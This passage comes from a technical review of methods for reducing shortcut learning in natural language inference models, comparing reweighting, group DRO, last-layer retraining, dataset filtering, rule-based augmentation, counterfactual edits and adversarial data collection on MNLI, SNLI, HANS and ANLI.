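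Multiplying bias models' predictions can count the same evidence twice. If two bias models respond to the same cue and each assigns a label a probability of 0.8 and the other two labels 0.1 each, their product gives that label 0.97, and the main model learns almost nothing from the example. *Debiased focal loss* avoids this by averaging the bias models' outputs. *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* (2023) also merges its bias models' predictions into a single distribution before taking the product. Neither approach protects against a shortcut that none of the bias models has captured.

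All of these methods also require control over the training loss. Stacey and colleagues point out that companies offering fine-tuning for closed models don't let customers change the loss, so the main thing customers can adjust is the choice of training examples.

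## Does giving more weight to hard or neglected examples help?

Giving more weight to hard or neglected examples typically raises BERT-base's score on HANS by about 10 points and lowers its MNLI score by about one point, but it seldom helps on the MNLI stress tests. Some methods require a researcher to name the shortcut and sort the training examples by it. Others assume that the neglected examples are the ones a model gets wrong.

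### Minimising the loss of the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss:

$$\min_\theta \max_{g} \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell_i(\theta)$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$ and $\ell_i$ is the cross-entropy loss on example $i$. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, applied it to BERT-base and MNLI. They sorted the examples into six groups, by label and by whether the hypothesis contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". They also redivided the dataset and trained on only half of it, which left enough rare examples for testing.

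The group sizes below come from *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021). The accuracies are for BERT with standard fine-tuning, as measured in *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021).

| Label | Negation word in hypothesis | Training examples | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | No | 67,376 | 86.1 |
| Neutral | No | 66,630 | 81.8 |
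| Contradiction | No | 57,498 | 77.0 |
| Contradiction | Yes | 11,158 | 94.5 |
| Neutral | Yes | 1,992 | 67.9 |
| Entailment | Yes | 1,521 | 80.4 |

About 76 per cent of hypotheses with a negation word are contradictions, and BERT does best on these. It does worst on the neutral ones, even though entailed ones are rarer.

Computing every group's full loss before each training step would be slow. Sagawa and colleagues therefore keep a running weight $q_g$ for each group. Each step works as follows:

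1. Draw a group at random, and an example from that group.
2. Multiply the group's weight by $\exp(\eta\,\ell)$, where $\ell$ is the loss on the example and $\eta$ is a step size, then rescale all the weights to add up to 1.
3. Update the model with the gradient of the example's loss, multiplied by $q_g$.

Suppose one group has a loss of 1.0, the other five have a loss of 0.3, and $\eta$ is 0.1. If the losses stay the same for ten draws from each group, the high-loss group's weight grows to about twice that of any other group (a factor of $e^{0.7}$), and its share of the total weight rises from 17 to 29 per cent. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which put all the weight on the worst group at each step, was unstable in some settings.

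### Why group DRO needed early stopping

Group DRO did almost nothing for MNLI when BERT trained for 20 epochs.

| Training | Epochs | Worst group, training (%) | Worst group, test (%) | Average, test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 20 | 99.9 | 65.7 | 82.5 |
| Group DRO | 20 | 99.0 | 66.4 | 82.0 |
| Standard | 3 | 78.6 | 66.0 | 82.8 |
| Group DRO | 3 | 83.3 | 77.7 | 81.4 |

After 20 epochs, BERT had memorised nearly all the training examples, including the rare ones. Every group's training loss was then close to zero, so minimising the largest group loss, as group DRO does, led to much the same model as minimising the average. After three epochs, BERT couldn't yet fit all the examples. Group DRO then raised accuracy on the rare groups and lowered it somewhat on the common ones, and this carried over to the test set.

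A strong penalty on large weights worked as well as early stopping on two image datasets, but it didn't help BERT on MNLI. Longer training made no difference to the worst group under standard fine-tuning, although it helped Bandel and colleagues' models on HANS.

### Balancing the groups

A simpler method gives each group a fixed weight in inverse proportion to its size. When Sagawa and colleagues tried this on MNLI, worst-group accuracy fell to 64.8 per cent, slightly below standard fine-tuning. They think the weights put too much emphasis on one rare group at the expense of the others. They also proved that if the loss is convex, some set of fixed weights gives the same model as group DRO, but that such weights may not exist for a neural network. In their counterexample, one model has a loss of at most 0.6 on each of two examples, but minimising any fixed weighted average of the losses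 gives a model with a loss of 1.0 on one of them.

Idrissi and colleagues compared group DRO with two simple ways of balancing groups on four benchmarks, including MNLI. One method cuts every group down to the size of the smallest, and the other samples each group equally often. Cutting the groups down gave an average worst-group accuracy of 78.8 per cent, close to group DRO's 80.5. They conclude that simple balancing is competitive with more complicated methods. MNLI is the exception, as group DRO scored 78.0 per cent there, compared with 68.9 for cutting the groups down and 69.6 for sampling them equally often.

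Their explanation is that negation is a mild shortcut in MNLI, since only 7 per cent of hypotheses contain one of the four words, and that balancing the groups is a drastic correction. Cutting the groups to equal size leaves 9,126 of the 206,175 training examples. Sampling the groups equally instead repeats each entailed hypothesis with a negation word about 23 times per epoch, which makes it easy to memorise. Group DRO, by contrast, adds weight to a group only while its loss is high. Even so, the model trained on 9,126 examples did no worse on the worst group than standard fine-tuning on the full set, which scored 67.6 per cent, so most of the data evidently did little to improve accuracy on that group.

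### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, leave the encoder alone and replace the classifier on top of it:

1. Fine-tune the whole network as usual.
2. Take examples that the network has not trained on, and draw the same number from each group.
3. Discard the old classifier and train a new linear one on this balanced set, with a penalty that lets it ignore features it does not need.

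They repeat the last two steps with ten random balanced sets and average the resulting weights. On MNLI, worst-group accuracy rose from 65.9 to 74.7 per cent, about three quarters of the gain from group DRO, and average accuracy fell by less than a point. The balanced sets are small because MNLI's smallest group probably has only about 600 examples in the validation data they used.

This result supports Delbari and Pilehvar's view that, at least for negation, the encoder has the information and the classifier misuses it. It seems to conflict with Ravuru and Srivastava's failure to improve on HANS by retraining BERT's classifier. That may be because they reused examples the encoder had already fitted, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues found that retraining works much better on held-out data. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*,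 did improve on HANS by retraining the last layer, from 62.4 to 72.3 per cent.

However, the shortcut stays in the encoder's output, so the new classifier may still use it. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023, *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*) examined the method on medical data and found that it can raise worst-group accuracy but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

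### Training twice

Just Train Twice, the method that Liu and colleagues' paper introduces, doesn't need group labels for the training set. It uses a model's early mistakes to find the neglected examples:

1. Fine-tune a model for a short time.
2. Collect the training examples it gets wrong, called the error set.
3. Fine-tune a new model on the whole training set, with each example in the error set repeated several times.

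Liu and colleagues report that giving more weight to hard or neglected examples raised worst-group accuracy on MNLI from 67.9 to 72.6 per cent but lowered average accuracy from 82.4 to 78.6 per cent.

The error set did not isolate the worst group, neutral hypotheses with a negation word, very well. It included 67 per cent of them, but they made up only 2.2 per cent of the set, compared with 1.0 per cent of the training data. These figures imply that the error set contained about 30 per cent of all training examples. Its most over-represented large group was contradictions without a negation word, which a model relying on negation would also get wrong. Most of the extra weight still went to examples that were difficult for other reasons.

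Idrissi and colleagues found no gain when they reran Just Train Twice on MNLI. It scored 67.5 per cent on the worst group, against 67.6 for standard fine-tuning. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each method, with five runs per combination. The next table compares the MNLI results.

| Method | Source | Group labels used to train | Average (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Sagawa and colleagues | None | 82.8 | 66.4 |
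| Fixed weights by group size | Sagawa and colleagues | Training set | 81.2 | 64.8 |
| Group DRO | Sagawa and colleagues | Training set | 81.4 | 77.7 |
| Equal sampling of groups | Idrissi and colleagues | Training set | – | 69.6 |
| Last-layer retraining | Kirichenko and colleagues | Validation set | 82.1 | 74.7 |
| Just Train Twice | Liu and colleagues | None | 78.6 | 72.6 |
| Just Train Twice | Idrissi and colleagues | None | – | 67.5 |

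Liu and colleagues also tried a method that always trains on the examples that currently have the highest loss. It reached only 68.0 per cent on MNLI's worst group. They suspect this is because the selection constantly changes. On a dataset of bird photographs, updating the error set every 10 or 20 epochs instead of every 50 lowered Just Train Twice's score by more than 11 points.

### Forgettable examples and learned weights

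In 2021, Yaghoobzadeh and others proposed fine-tuning a model on the whole dataset, then fine-tuning it further on the "forgettable" examples alone. These are training examples that a model gets right at some point and later gets wrong, or never gets right. Korakakis and Vlachos (2023), in *Improving the robustness of NLI models with minimax training*, quote the method's scores as 83.1 per cent on MNLI and 70.5 on HANS, compared with 84.4 and 62.6 for standard fine-tuning.

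Their own method has no fixed list of hard examples. A small auxiliary network $g_\phi$ assigns the weights, and the two networks pull the same loss in opposite directions:

$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \sum_i g_\phi(x_i, y_i)\,\ell_i(\theta)$$

where $x_i$ is the premise and hypothesis and $y_i$ is the label. Training goes as follows:

1. Fine-tune BERT normally for three epochs, long enough for it to pick up the shortcuts.
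2. For each new batch, let the auxiliary network give every example a weight. Scale the weights to average 1, then add 1 to each so that no example drops out.
3. Update BERT to lower the weighted loss.
4. Update the auxiliary network to raise it, which moves weight towards the examples that BERT finds hard.

BERT-base then scored 72.8 per cent on HANS and 83.6 on MNLI. Extra training time can't explain the gain, because when Korakakis and Vlachos reversed the weights, so that the hardest examples got the least, HANS accuracy fell to 59.6 per cent. The easy examples mattered too. Without the added 1, the auxiliary network could give them little or no weight, and accuracy dropped to 80.1 per cent on MNLI and 69.9 on HANS.

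The benefit was smaller on other datasets. When models were trained on SNLI, minimax training beat standard fine-tuning by 5.1 points on SciTail and 3.2 on SPR, but by less than a point on each of four other datasets, and it did slightly worse on a diagnostic set from GLUE. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' product of experts also helped most on SciTail and SPR, so those two datasets may be unusually sensitive to SNLI's artefacts.

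### Mixing common and neglected examples

Korakakis and colleagues change what the classifier sees instead of how much each example counts. Their method, InterpoLL, blends a little of a minority example, on which a common shortcut gives the wrong label, into each of the others:

1. Train a very small BERT on the dataset. Treat the examples it gets wrong as minority examples and the rest as majority examples.
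2. For each majority example $x_i$ in a batch, pick a random minority example $x_j$ with the same label.
3. Mix their encoder outputs, $z_i = (1-\lambda)f(x_i) + \lambda f(x_j)$, with $\lambda$ drawn at random between 0 and 0.5.
4. Train the network to predict the shared label from $z_i$. Leave the minority examples unmixed.

For example, an entailment with full word overlap might be mixed with the pair "A couple sits in the grass" and "People are outside", which share no words. The label stays the same but the overlap signal gets weaker, so the classifier is less likely to depend on it.

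Korakakis and colleagues compared this with most of the earlier methods, using BERT-base and five runs each.

| Method | MNLI (%) | HANS (%) | MNLI stress tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.9 | 62.4 | 62.9 |
| Product of experts | 83.8 | 69.7 | 61.9 |
| Just Train Twice | 84.1 | 71.8 | 62.8 |
| Last-layer retraining | 84.4 | 72.3 | 63.1 |
| Minimax training | 83.5 | 72.4 | 62.6 |
| Group DRO | 84.3 | 72.5 | 63.1 |
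| InterpoLL | 84.6 | 75.6 | 66.5 |

Four quite different methods reach about 72 per cent on HANS, but none of them changes the stress test scores by more than half a point. Giving more weight to pairs that break the overlap rule can't teach a model to handle hypotheses that end in "and false is not true", because MNLI has no such sentences. InterpoLL is the only method in the table that improves both HANS and stress test scores.

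About half of InterpoLL's gain on HANS doesn't depend on finding minority examples. Mixup, an older technique that blends random pairs of examples and their labels, reached 69.3 per cent. InterpoLL's selection of minority examples may also be less precise than it looks. Korakakis and colleagues report that their small BERT found 95 per cent of MNLI's minority examples, but not how many other examples it flagged. Just Train Twice shows that this number can be large.

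InterpoLL also helped a stronger encoder, raising RoBERTa-large's score on HANS from 74.7 per cent to 80.1.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) tries to identify shortcuts by their instability. It splits the training data into subsets, called environments, in which the shortcut predicts the label more or less reliably. It then looks for a model that is equally well calibrated in all of them, by minimising

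$$\sum_e \left( R_e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\lVert \nabla_{w}\, R_e(w \cdot \Phi)\big|_{w=1} \right\rVert^2 \right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the model, $R_e$ is its average loss in environment $e$, and $w$ multiplies its output scores. The second term is large when scaling the scores up or down would lower the loss in that environment. Suppose overlap predicts *entailment* correctly 90 per cent of the time in one environment and 70 per cent in another. A model that relies on overlap ought to be more confident in the 90 per cent environment, so no single scale suits both, and it pays a penalty.

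*IRM—when it works and when it doesn't* (Dranker, He and Belinkov, 2021) tested this on NLI in increasingly realistic settings. One was a toy task with one-letter premises and hypotheses, plus an added letter that usually indicated the correct label in training but always indicated the wrong one in testing. Standard training scored 0 per cent and IRM scored 100 per cent.

IRM's advantage over standard training shrank on real text. When artificial markers were planted in SNLI and all pointed to the wrong label at test time, BERT scored 79.2 per cent with standard training and 83.5 with IRM, compared with 88.9 for a model not exposed to the markers. For SNLI's natural artefacts, Dranker and colleagues built the environments with a hypothesis-only bias model. IRM raised accuracy from 62.6 to 65.1 per cent on the examples the bias model got wrong, but lowered it from 97.4 to 91.4 on those it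 got right. For word overlap in MNLI, IRM gained 1.5 points with a standard deviation of almost 4, and it did worse than standard training on HANS.

By varying one factor at a time, they found that IRM tends to win only when three conditions hold:

- many training examples contain the shortcut
- the shortcut strongly predicts the label
- the training set is large

When any of these conditions was missing, standard training did better, and some IRM runs fell to near-chance accuracy. The first condition is a particular problem for HANS because fewer than 1 per cent of MNLI's training pairs have full word overlap, by McCoy and colleagues' count. IRM therefore has few examples from which to detect that the rule is unreliable.

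### Hard examples are often mislabelled

Methods that look for hard examples also emphasise mislabelled ones, as do the losses that use a weak bias model. Korakakis and Vlachos acknowledge this, and their list of heavily weighted examples includes one with the premise "Some people do I know", the hypothesis "I do know some people" and the label *neutral*. The label should surely be *entailment*, but the example got more than three times the weight of the easiest ones.

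A single MNLI annotator's label differs from the gold label about 11 per cent of the time. If 11 per cent of the training labels are doubtful in this way, and the first model in Just Train Twice disagrees with nearly all of them, a rough estimate is that they would make up more than a third of the error set that the method upweights, compared with 2.2 per cent for the worst group. Dranker and colleagues also found that annotators agreed much less on SNLI examples where the shortcut fails, so no training method may be able to fix part of the low accuracy on those examples. When Stacey and colleagues put more misclassified examples into GPT-4o-mini's fine-tuning data, average OOD accuracy did not improve.

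The only direct test of the effect of mislabelled examples here is hard to interpret. Korakakis and colleagues gave 5 per cent of MNLI's training examples a wrong label. InterpoLL then scored 64.8 per cent on MNLI, and the four other robustness methods they tried scored 35 to 38. But standard fine-tuning fell from 84.9 to 41.8 per cent, far more than 5 per cent of wrong labels should cause. Something else probably went wrong, so the experiment is weak evidence that InterpoLL resists noise. The other four methods did score below standard fine-tuning, which fits the worry about mislabelled examples.

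### Choosing settings without knowing the shortcut

Just Train Twice needs no group labels for training, but Liu and colleagues used a group-labelled validation set to decide how long to train the first model and how many times to repeat the examples it got wrong. When they chose these settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on the bird photographs fell from 86.7 to 62.5 per cent. Idrissi and colleagues found that choosing by average accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy for every method they tried, including standard fine-tuning, by between 10 and 24 points averaged over the four benchmarks.

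Kirichenko and colleagues point out that nearly all methods in this field depend on group-labelled data for tuning, and argue that anyone who has such data should also train on it. Tuning does not require much of this data. On the bird photographs, Just Train Twice did as well with 119 validation images as with ten times as many.

For NLI, the labels are easy to produce once a researcher knows what to check for, because a short program can look for negation words in a hypothesis or count the words it shares with the premise. Minimax training is presented as needing no knowledge of the shortcut, yet its HANS score was high only when the initial fine-tuning lasted two or three epochs, and a researcher without HANS would have struggled to find that out. Tuning on HANS is unlikely to account for the whole 10-point gain, since Zhou and colleagues gained less than 3 points by choosing BERT's checkpoints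 that way. But for a new dataset whose shortcuts nobody has identified, there is no equivalent of HANS to tune on.

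## Does filtering, rewriting or adding human-made examples help?

Unlike reweighting, changing a dataset can supply examples it lacks. Adding about a thousand sentences generated by a simple rule taught BERT much of what it had not learned about word order from MNLI. Deleting easy examples also raises HANS scores. Training on hand-edited examples has worked no better on other datasets than training on the same number of ordinary ones.

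### Deleting predictable examples

AFLite is a filter that deletes examples whose labels are too easy to predict. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied it to SNLI as follows:

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa-large on a random 10 per cent of the training set, then set those examples aside. Use the model to turn every other example into a list of numbers.
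2. Split the other examples at random, train a linear classifier on one part, and have it predict the labels of the rest. Repeat with many different splits.
3. Give each example a predictability score, which is the share of these predictions that were right.
4. Delete the highest-scoring examples, up to a fixed number per round, provided that they score above a threshold.
5. Repeat from step 2 until few examples exceed the threshold or the dataset reaches a minimum size.

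Classifiers score only examples they did not train on, so a high score means that patterns in other examples, which nobody has to identify, are enough to predict the label.

The filter cut SNLI from 550,000 training examples to 182,000. The table gives RoBERTa-large's accuracy, averaged over five runs, on the HANS pairs where each heuristic fails.

| Training data | Examples | Lexical overlap (%) | Subsequence (%) | Constituent (%) |
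|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of SNLI | 550,000 | 88.4 | 28.2 | 21.7 |
| Random subset | 182,000 | 56.6 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| Filtered by AFLite | 182,000 | 94.1 | 46.3 | 38.5 |

The filtered set beats the full one, which is impressive because removing two thirds of the data at random lowers the lexical overlap score by 32 points. The constituent score is unreliable, with a standard deviation of 15 points. All three columns cover only non-entailed pairs, so a model could score higher just by answering *entailment* less often.

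The benefit was much smaller elsewhere. On GLUE's diagnostic set and the MNLI stress tests, models trained on the filtered and full sets scored within three points of each other, and each did better on some tests. When Le Bras and colleagues fine-tuned both models further on ANLI's training data, the one first trained on filtered SNLI scored 6.6, 0.8 and 2.7 points higher on the three rounds.

The best-known result from this work is a fall in RoBERTa's SNLI accuracy from 92.6 to 62.6 per cent. This experiment used stricter filtering, which left 92,000 training examples, and it also filtered the development set, which made the test harder. The fall therefore doesn't measure the effect of filtering the training data alone. A model trained on 92,000 random examples still scored 88.3 per cent on the unfiltered development set. The accuracy of a RoBERTa model given only the hypothesis fell from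 72.0 to 48.5 per cent, which suggests that the filter removed many annotation artefacts.

Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1 to 77.8 per cent. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may delete examples that are simply easy. It probably also keeps many mislabelled examples, since wrong labels are hard to predict.

### Keeping the examples a model wavers on

Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, offer a way to separate useful difficulty from bad labels. They record the probability $p_e$ that the model gives to the gold label of example $i$ after each of $E$ training epochs, and compute its mean (confidence) and standard deviation (variability):

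$$\hat\mu_i = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e(y_i \mid x_i), \qquad \hat\sigma_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\left(p_e(y_i \mid x_i) - \hat\mu_i\right)^2}$$

An example whose probabilities run 0.2, 0.9, 0.3, 0.8 has a confidence of 0.55 and a variability of 0.30, so it counts as *ambiguous*. One that stays near 0.97 is *easy to learn*, and one that stays near 0.05 is *hard to learn*. Most SNLI examples are easy to learn.

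They then trained RoBERTa-large from scratch on a third of each dataset, chosen in different ways, and tested it on GLUE's diagnostic set.

| Training data | SNLI test (%) | Diagnostic set, after SNLI (%) | MNLI matched (%) | Diagnostic set, after MNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 92.0 | 61.8 | 90.2 | 65.0 |
| Random third | 91.3 | 60.4 | 89.8 | 64.6 |
| Hardest third | 91.8 | 62.0 | 89.5 | 65.3 |
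| Most ambiguous third | 92.2 | 63.5 | 90.1 | 66.9 |

Training on only the most ambiguous third of the examples doesn't lower the in-distribution score, and it raises the score on the diagnostic set by just under two points. The scores are the best of three runs, so some of that gain may be luck. The method also doesn't save any computing, because finding the ambiguous examples requires training on the whole dataset first.

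The hard-to-learn examples include many labelling errors. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect deliberately flipped labels from the confidence score alone. A version for SNLI flagged about 15,000 of 500,000 training examples. Two of the researchers relabelled 50 flagged examples and 50 others without seeing the original labels. They judged 76 per cent of the flagged examples and 4 per cent of the others to be mislabelled or ambiguous. This supports the worry that methods which upweight hard examples also upweight labelling errors.

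Models need a few easy examples to learn. RoBERTa did no better than chance on WinoGrande, a fill-in-the-blank test of common sense, when it trained on only the most ambiguous 17 per cent of the data. Replacing a tenth of those examples with easy ones allowed it to learn.

### Adding sentences made by rule

Filtering cannot help with a construction the dataset doesn't contain. The most direct fix is to add examples of it. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new HANS-like pairs to MNLI, covering all 30 templates. BERT then did very well on HANS, and its MNLI accuracy barely changed, going from 84.1 to 84.4 per cent. Decomposable Attention still failed on templates that depend on word order, and its MNLI accuracy fell by 6 points.

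To test whether BERT had learned more than the templates it was trained on, they also withheld some templates from training and tested it on those. It handled withheld sentences that open with an adverb, where the answer depends on whether the word is "certainly" or "probably". But it scored 0 per cent on withheld passives whose correct label was *entailment*. The training data still had passives labelled *non-entailment*, and BERT had apparently replaced its earlier shortcut with the rule that a passive premise never entails anything.

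The added examples also helped outside HANS, on a separate set of comparisons. In these, a model judges whether a sentence such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog" still holds with the animals swapped. The examples helped a lot with short sentences and a little with long ones. McCoy and colleagues suspect that sentence length matters because most HANS sentences are short.

In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) added far fewer examples and got a clearer answer about transfer. They considered two explanations for BERT's failure on HANS. Either BERT lacks the syntactic knowledge it needs, or it has the knowledge but MNLI never shows that inference depends on it. If BERT has the knowledge, training it on a few examples of one construction should improve its accuracy on others.

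Their best method used an MNLI hypothesis, such as "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos", as a new premise. They swapped its subject and object to make the new hypothesis, "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", and labelled the pair *neutral*. They made sets of 101, 405 and 1,215 such pairs. Some labels are doubtful because, for example, if a buyer met a seller, the seller presumably also met the buyer.

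With the largest set of added examples, BERT's accuracy on HANS's non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs rose from 28 to 73 per cent, while its MNLI accuracy stayed at 84 per cent. Accuracy on pairs that swap subject and object reached 100 per cent with 405 added examples, but only 53 per cent with 101. McCoy and colleagues counted only 261 full-overlap counterexamples in MNLI, so 405 more is a large increase.

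Accuracy also rose on constructions that Min and colleagues had not added to the training data. It rose from 33 to 83 per cent on relative clauses, and from 41 to 89 per cent on pairs like "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" and "The doctors saw the manager". On pairs like "The managers heard the secretary resigned" and "The managers heard the secretary", it rose from 2 to 50 per cent, although the other subsequence examples improved much less. BERT evidently had some general knowledge of word order that a small addition to the training data could bring into use.

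Passives are again the exception. Accuracy on them was only 13 per cent after adding 1,215 inversion examples, and 1 per cent after adding 1,215 passive examples. Min and colleagues think BERT may lack the knowledge to handle passives and would need many more examples.

The 45-point gain also overstates the overall improvement, because accuracy on pairs where the overlap rule is right fell to about the same level as on pairs where it is wrong. If both ended up near 73 per cent, their average rose from a little over 60 per cent to a little over 70. That is still an improvement, which shuffling words at random did not produce.

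### Editing examples by hand

Rules can fix only known weaknesses. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, took a more general approach and asked crowdworkers to edit each example just enough to change its label. The original and its edited copy form a counterfactual pair.

Workers kept the SNLI premise "An older man with glasses raises his eyebrows in surprise" unchanged and edited the hypothesis once for each of the other two labels.

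| Hypothesis | Label | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| The man has no glasses. | Contradiction | Original |
| The man wears glasses. | Entailment | Negation removed |
| The man wears bifocals. | Neutral | Glasses made more specific |

The premise and the words "the man" now occur with all three labels, so they can't predict any of them. "Glasses" occurs with two. The remaining differences are between having and not having glasses, and between glasses and one type of glasses, and the label should depend on these. But "no" still occurs only with *contradiction*. Breaking that link requires editing the premise. If the man were "without glasses", the original hypothesis would be an entailment.

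Workers therefore edited premises too, which gave four edited copies of each original. Other workers checked the labels, and the researchers discarded about 9 per cent of the data. Each edit took roughly four minutes and cost 65 cents. *PairCFR* (2024), which uses the same data, reports 2,266 originals and 9,064 edited examples.

Kaushik and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on several mixtures.

| Training data | Examples | SNLI (%) | Edited premises (%) | Edited hypotheses (%) |
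|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 1,670 | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 |
| Originals and edits | 8,300 | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| Ordinary SNLI | 8,300 | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| Ordinary SNLI | 500,000 | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |

Training on the edits raises accuracy by 20 points on edited premises, where the same hypothesis appears with different labels, so a model must use both the premise and the hypothesis. The edits also remove most of the artefacts. A hypothesis-only network trained on 8,300 ordinary examples scored 60.2 per cent on SNLI. It scored 44.0 per cent when trained on both originals and edits, and when trained on edits alone it did slightly worse than always guessing the most common label.

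However, edited test examples are in distribution for a model trained on edits. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested on MNLI instead. They trained RoBERTa-base 20 times each on the 1,700 originals, on the originals plus their edits (8,300 examples in total), and on 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples. Training with the edits gave better results than training on the originals alone, but no better than training on the same number of ordinary examples. On the negation stress test, models trained with the edits did worse than both of the others. Accuracy on HANS was below 3 per cent for all three training sets.

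Part of the reason is that five versions of one example repeat most of the same words. The edited set has 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary one. Huang and colleagues conclude that if an edit takes a worker as long as a new example, there is no obvious reason to pay for edits as training data. They still think edits are useful for testing models.

### Why the edits teach too little

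Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer a better explanation than repetition alone. In their example, the premise describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating pizza. A worker changes the hypothesis from the two children "eating something" to "drinking something", which changes the label from *entailment* to *contradiction*. Every other word occurs once with each label, so a simple word-counting classifier gives those words, including "two", zero weight. The classifier then fails when somebody changes "two" to "three", which also reverses the label.

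Edits are supposed to make irrelevant features uninformative, but they also make relevant features uninformative if nobody edits them. Joshi and He show in a linear model that this can cause larger errors than using no edits, if the edited features carry too little of the information about the label.

They tested this by sorting the edits into types and training RoBERTa on one type at a time. Each training set had 1,400 examples, half of them edits. The columns show the type of edit in the test set.

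| Trained on | One word replaced (%) | Text inserted (%) | Phrase replaced (%) | Quantity changed (%) | Negation changed (%) | Text deleted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| One word replaced | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Text inserted | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase replaced | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

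Training on examples edited by replacing words improves accuracy on that type of edit but lowers it on all the others. Training on insertions lowers accuracy on negation by 14 points. Training on replaced phrases transfers best to other types of edit, presumably because the category is so broad. When Joshi and He mixed more types of edit into a training set of fixed size, accuracy on MNLI rose.

Collecting more edits of the same sort doesn't solve the problem. Training on edits gave better MNLI results than training on ordinary data below about 2,000 examples, but worse results above that, probably because new ordinary examples kept adding new features and new edits did not. A stronger encoder also did worse with edits. RoBERTa scored 70.0 per cent on MNLI with them and 73.8 without, while BERT, the weaker encoder, scored 60.2 with them and 59.7 without.

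The edits even strengthened known shortcuts. Workers chose the easiest way to do the task, as they had when writing SNLI, and often used a negation to create a contradiction. As a result, hypotheses with negation words were contradictions more often than in ordinary SNLI. Training on the edits lowered accuracy from 57.5 to 49.6 per cent on the negation stress test, and from 63.3 to 55.7 per cent on MNLI examples whose hypothesis is negated but not a contradiction. The link between high word overlap and *entailment* also became stronger.

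### Training on examples that fooled a model

Paying people to fool a model gives them a reason not to write examples in the easiest way. ANLI's writers tried to fool models over three rounds, and Nie and colleagues added each round's training data in turn. BERT-large's results are the clearest evidence for rounds 2 and 3, because the writers in those rounds were trying to fool RoBERTa.

| Training data | Round 1 (%) | Round 2 (%) | Round 3 (%) |
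|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MNLI | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| Plus round 1 | 44.2 | 32.6 | 29.3 |
| Plus rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 33.4 |
| Plus all three | 57.2 | 49.0 | 46.1 |

In rounds 2 and 3, training on a round's own data raises the score on that round's test set by about 13 points. Data from earlier rounds adds under 5 points in total to the round 3 score, so training on one set of mistakes helps only slightly with the next.

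Adding ANLI and FEVER to RoBERTa's training data raised its accuracy across ANLI from 31.1 to 53.7 per cent and changed its accuracy on SNLI and MNLI by no more than 0.2 points. It scored 49.7 per cent on test examples by writers who contributed nothing to the training data, so only a small part of the gain can come from learning particular writers' habits. Some of the gain comes from familiarity with the source text, since adding FEVER alone, which has no adversarial examples, raised RoBERTa's score on ANLI's round 1 from 47.6 to 54.0 per cent.

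Three rounds may be too few. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20, which was feasible because they used only ten premise paragraphs. They compared three groups of crowdworkers. One wrote hypotheses with no model to fool, one tried to fool a fixed RoBERTa-large, and one tried to fool a RoBERTa-large that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 hypotheses per round, and other workers checked the labels.

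The researchers and five other specialists wrote a test set of about a thousand hypotheses for the same paragraphs without any model in the loop, so it was not designed to favour adversarial training. For the first four rounds, training on ordinary data gave the best accuracy. By round 20 the order had reversed, and the model trained on data from the retrained opponent made 26 per cent fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. A reduction of that size would lower an error rate of 20 per cent, for example, to about 15. The model trained on data from the fixed opponent scored between the two.

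The adversarial hypotheses were more varied and had fewer artefacts. One required the model to work out that Michael Faraday had at least nine uncles and aunts, while a worker who wasn't trying to fool a model wrote that Faraday's mother was named Margaret. The early disadvantage helps explain why studies of one or a few rounds had mixed results. But the task had only two labels, and all the test hypotheses concerned the ten paragraphs used in training. The experiment doesn't show how many rounds it would take to get the same benefit on unfamiliar premises, where writers would have far more material to cover.

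### Filtering and augmentation on the same tests

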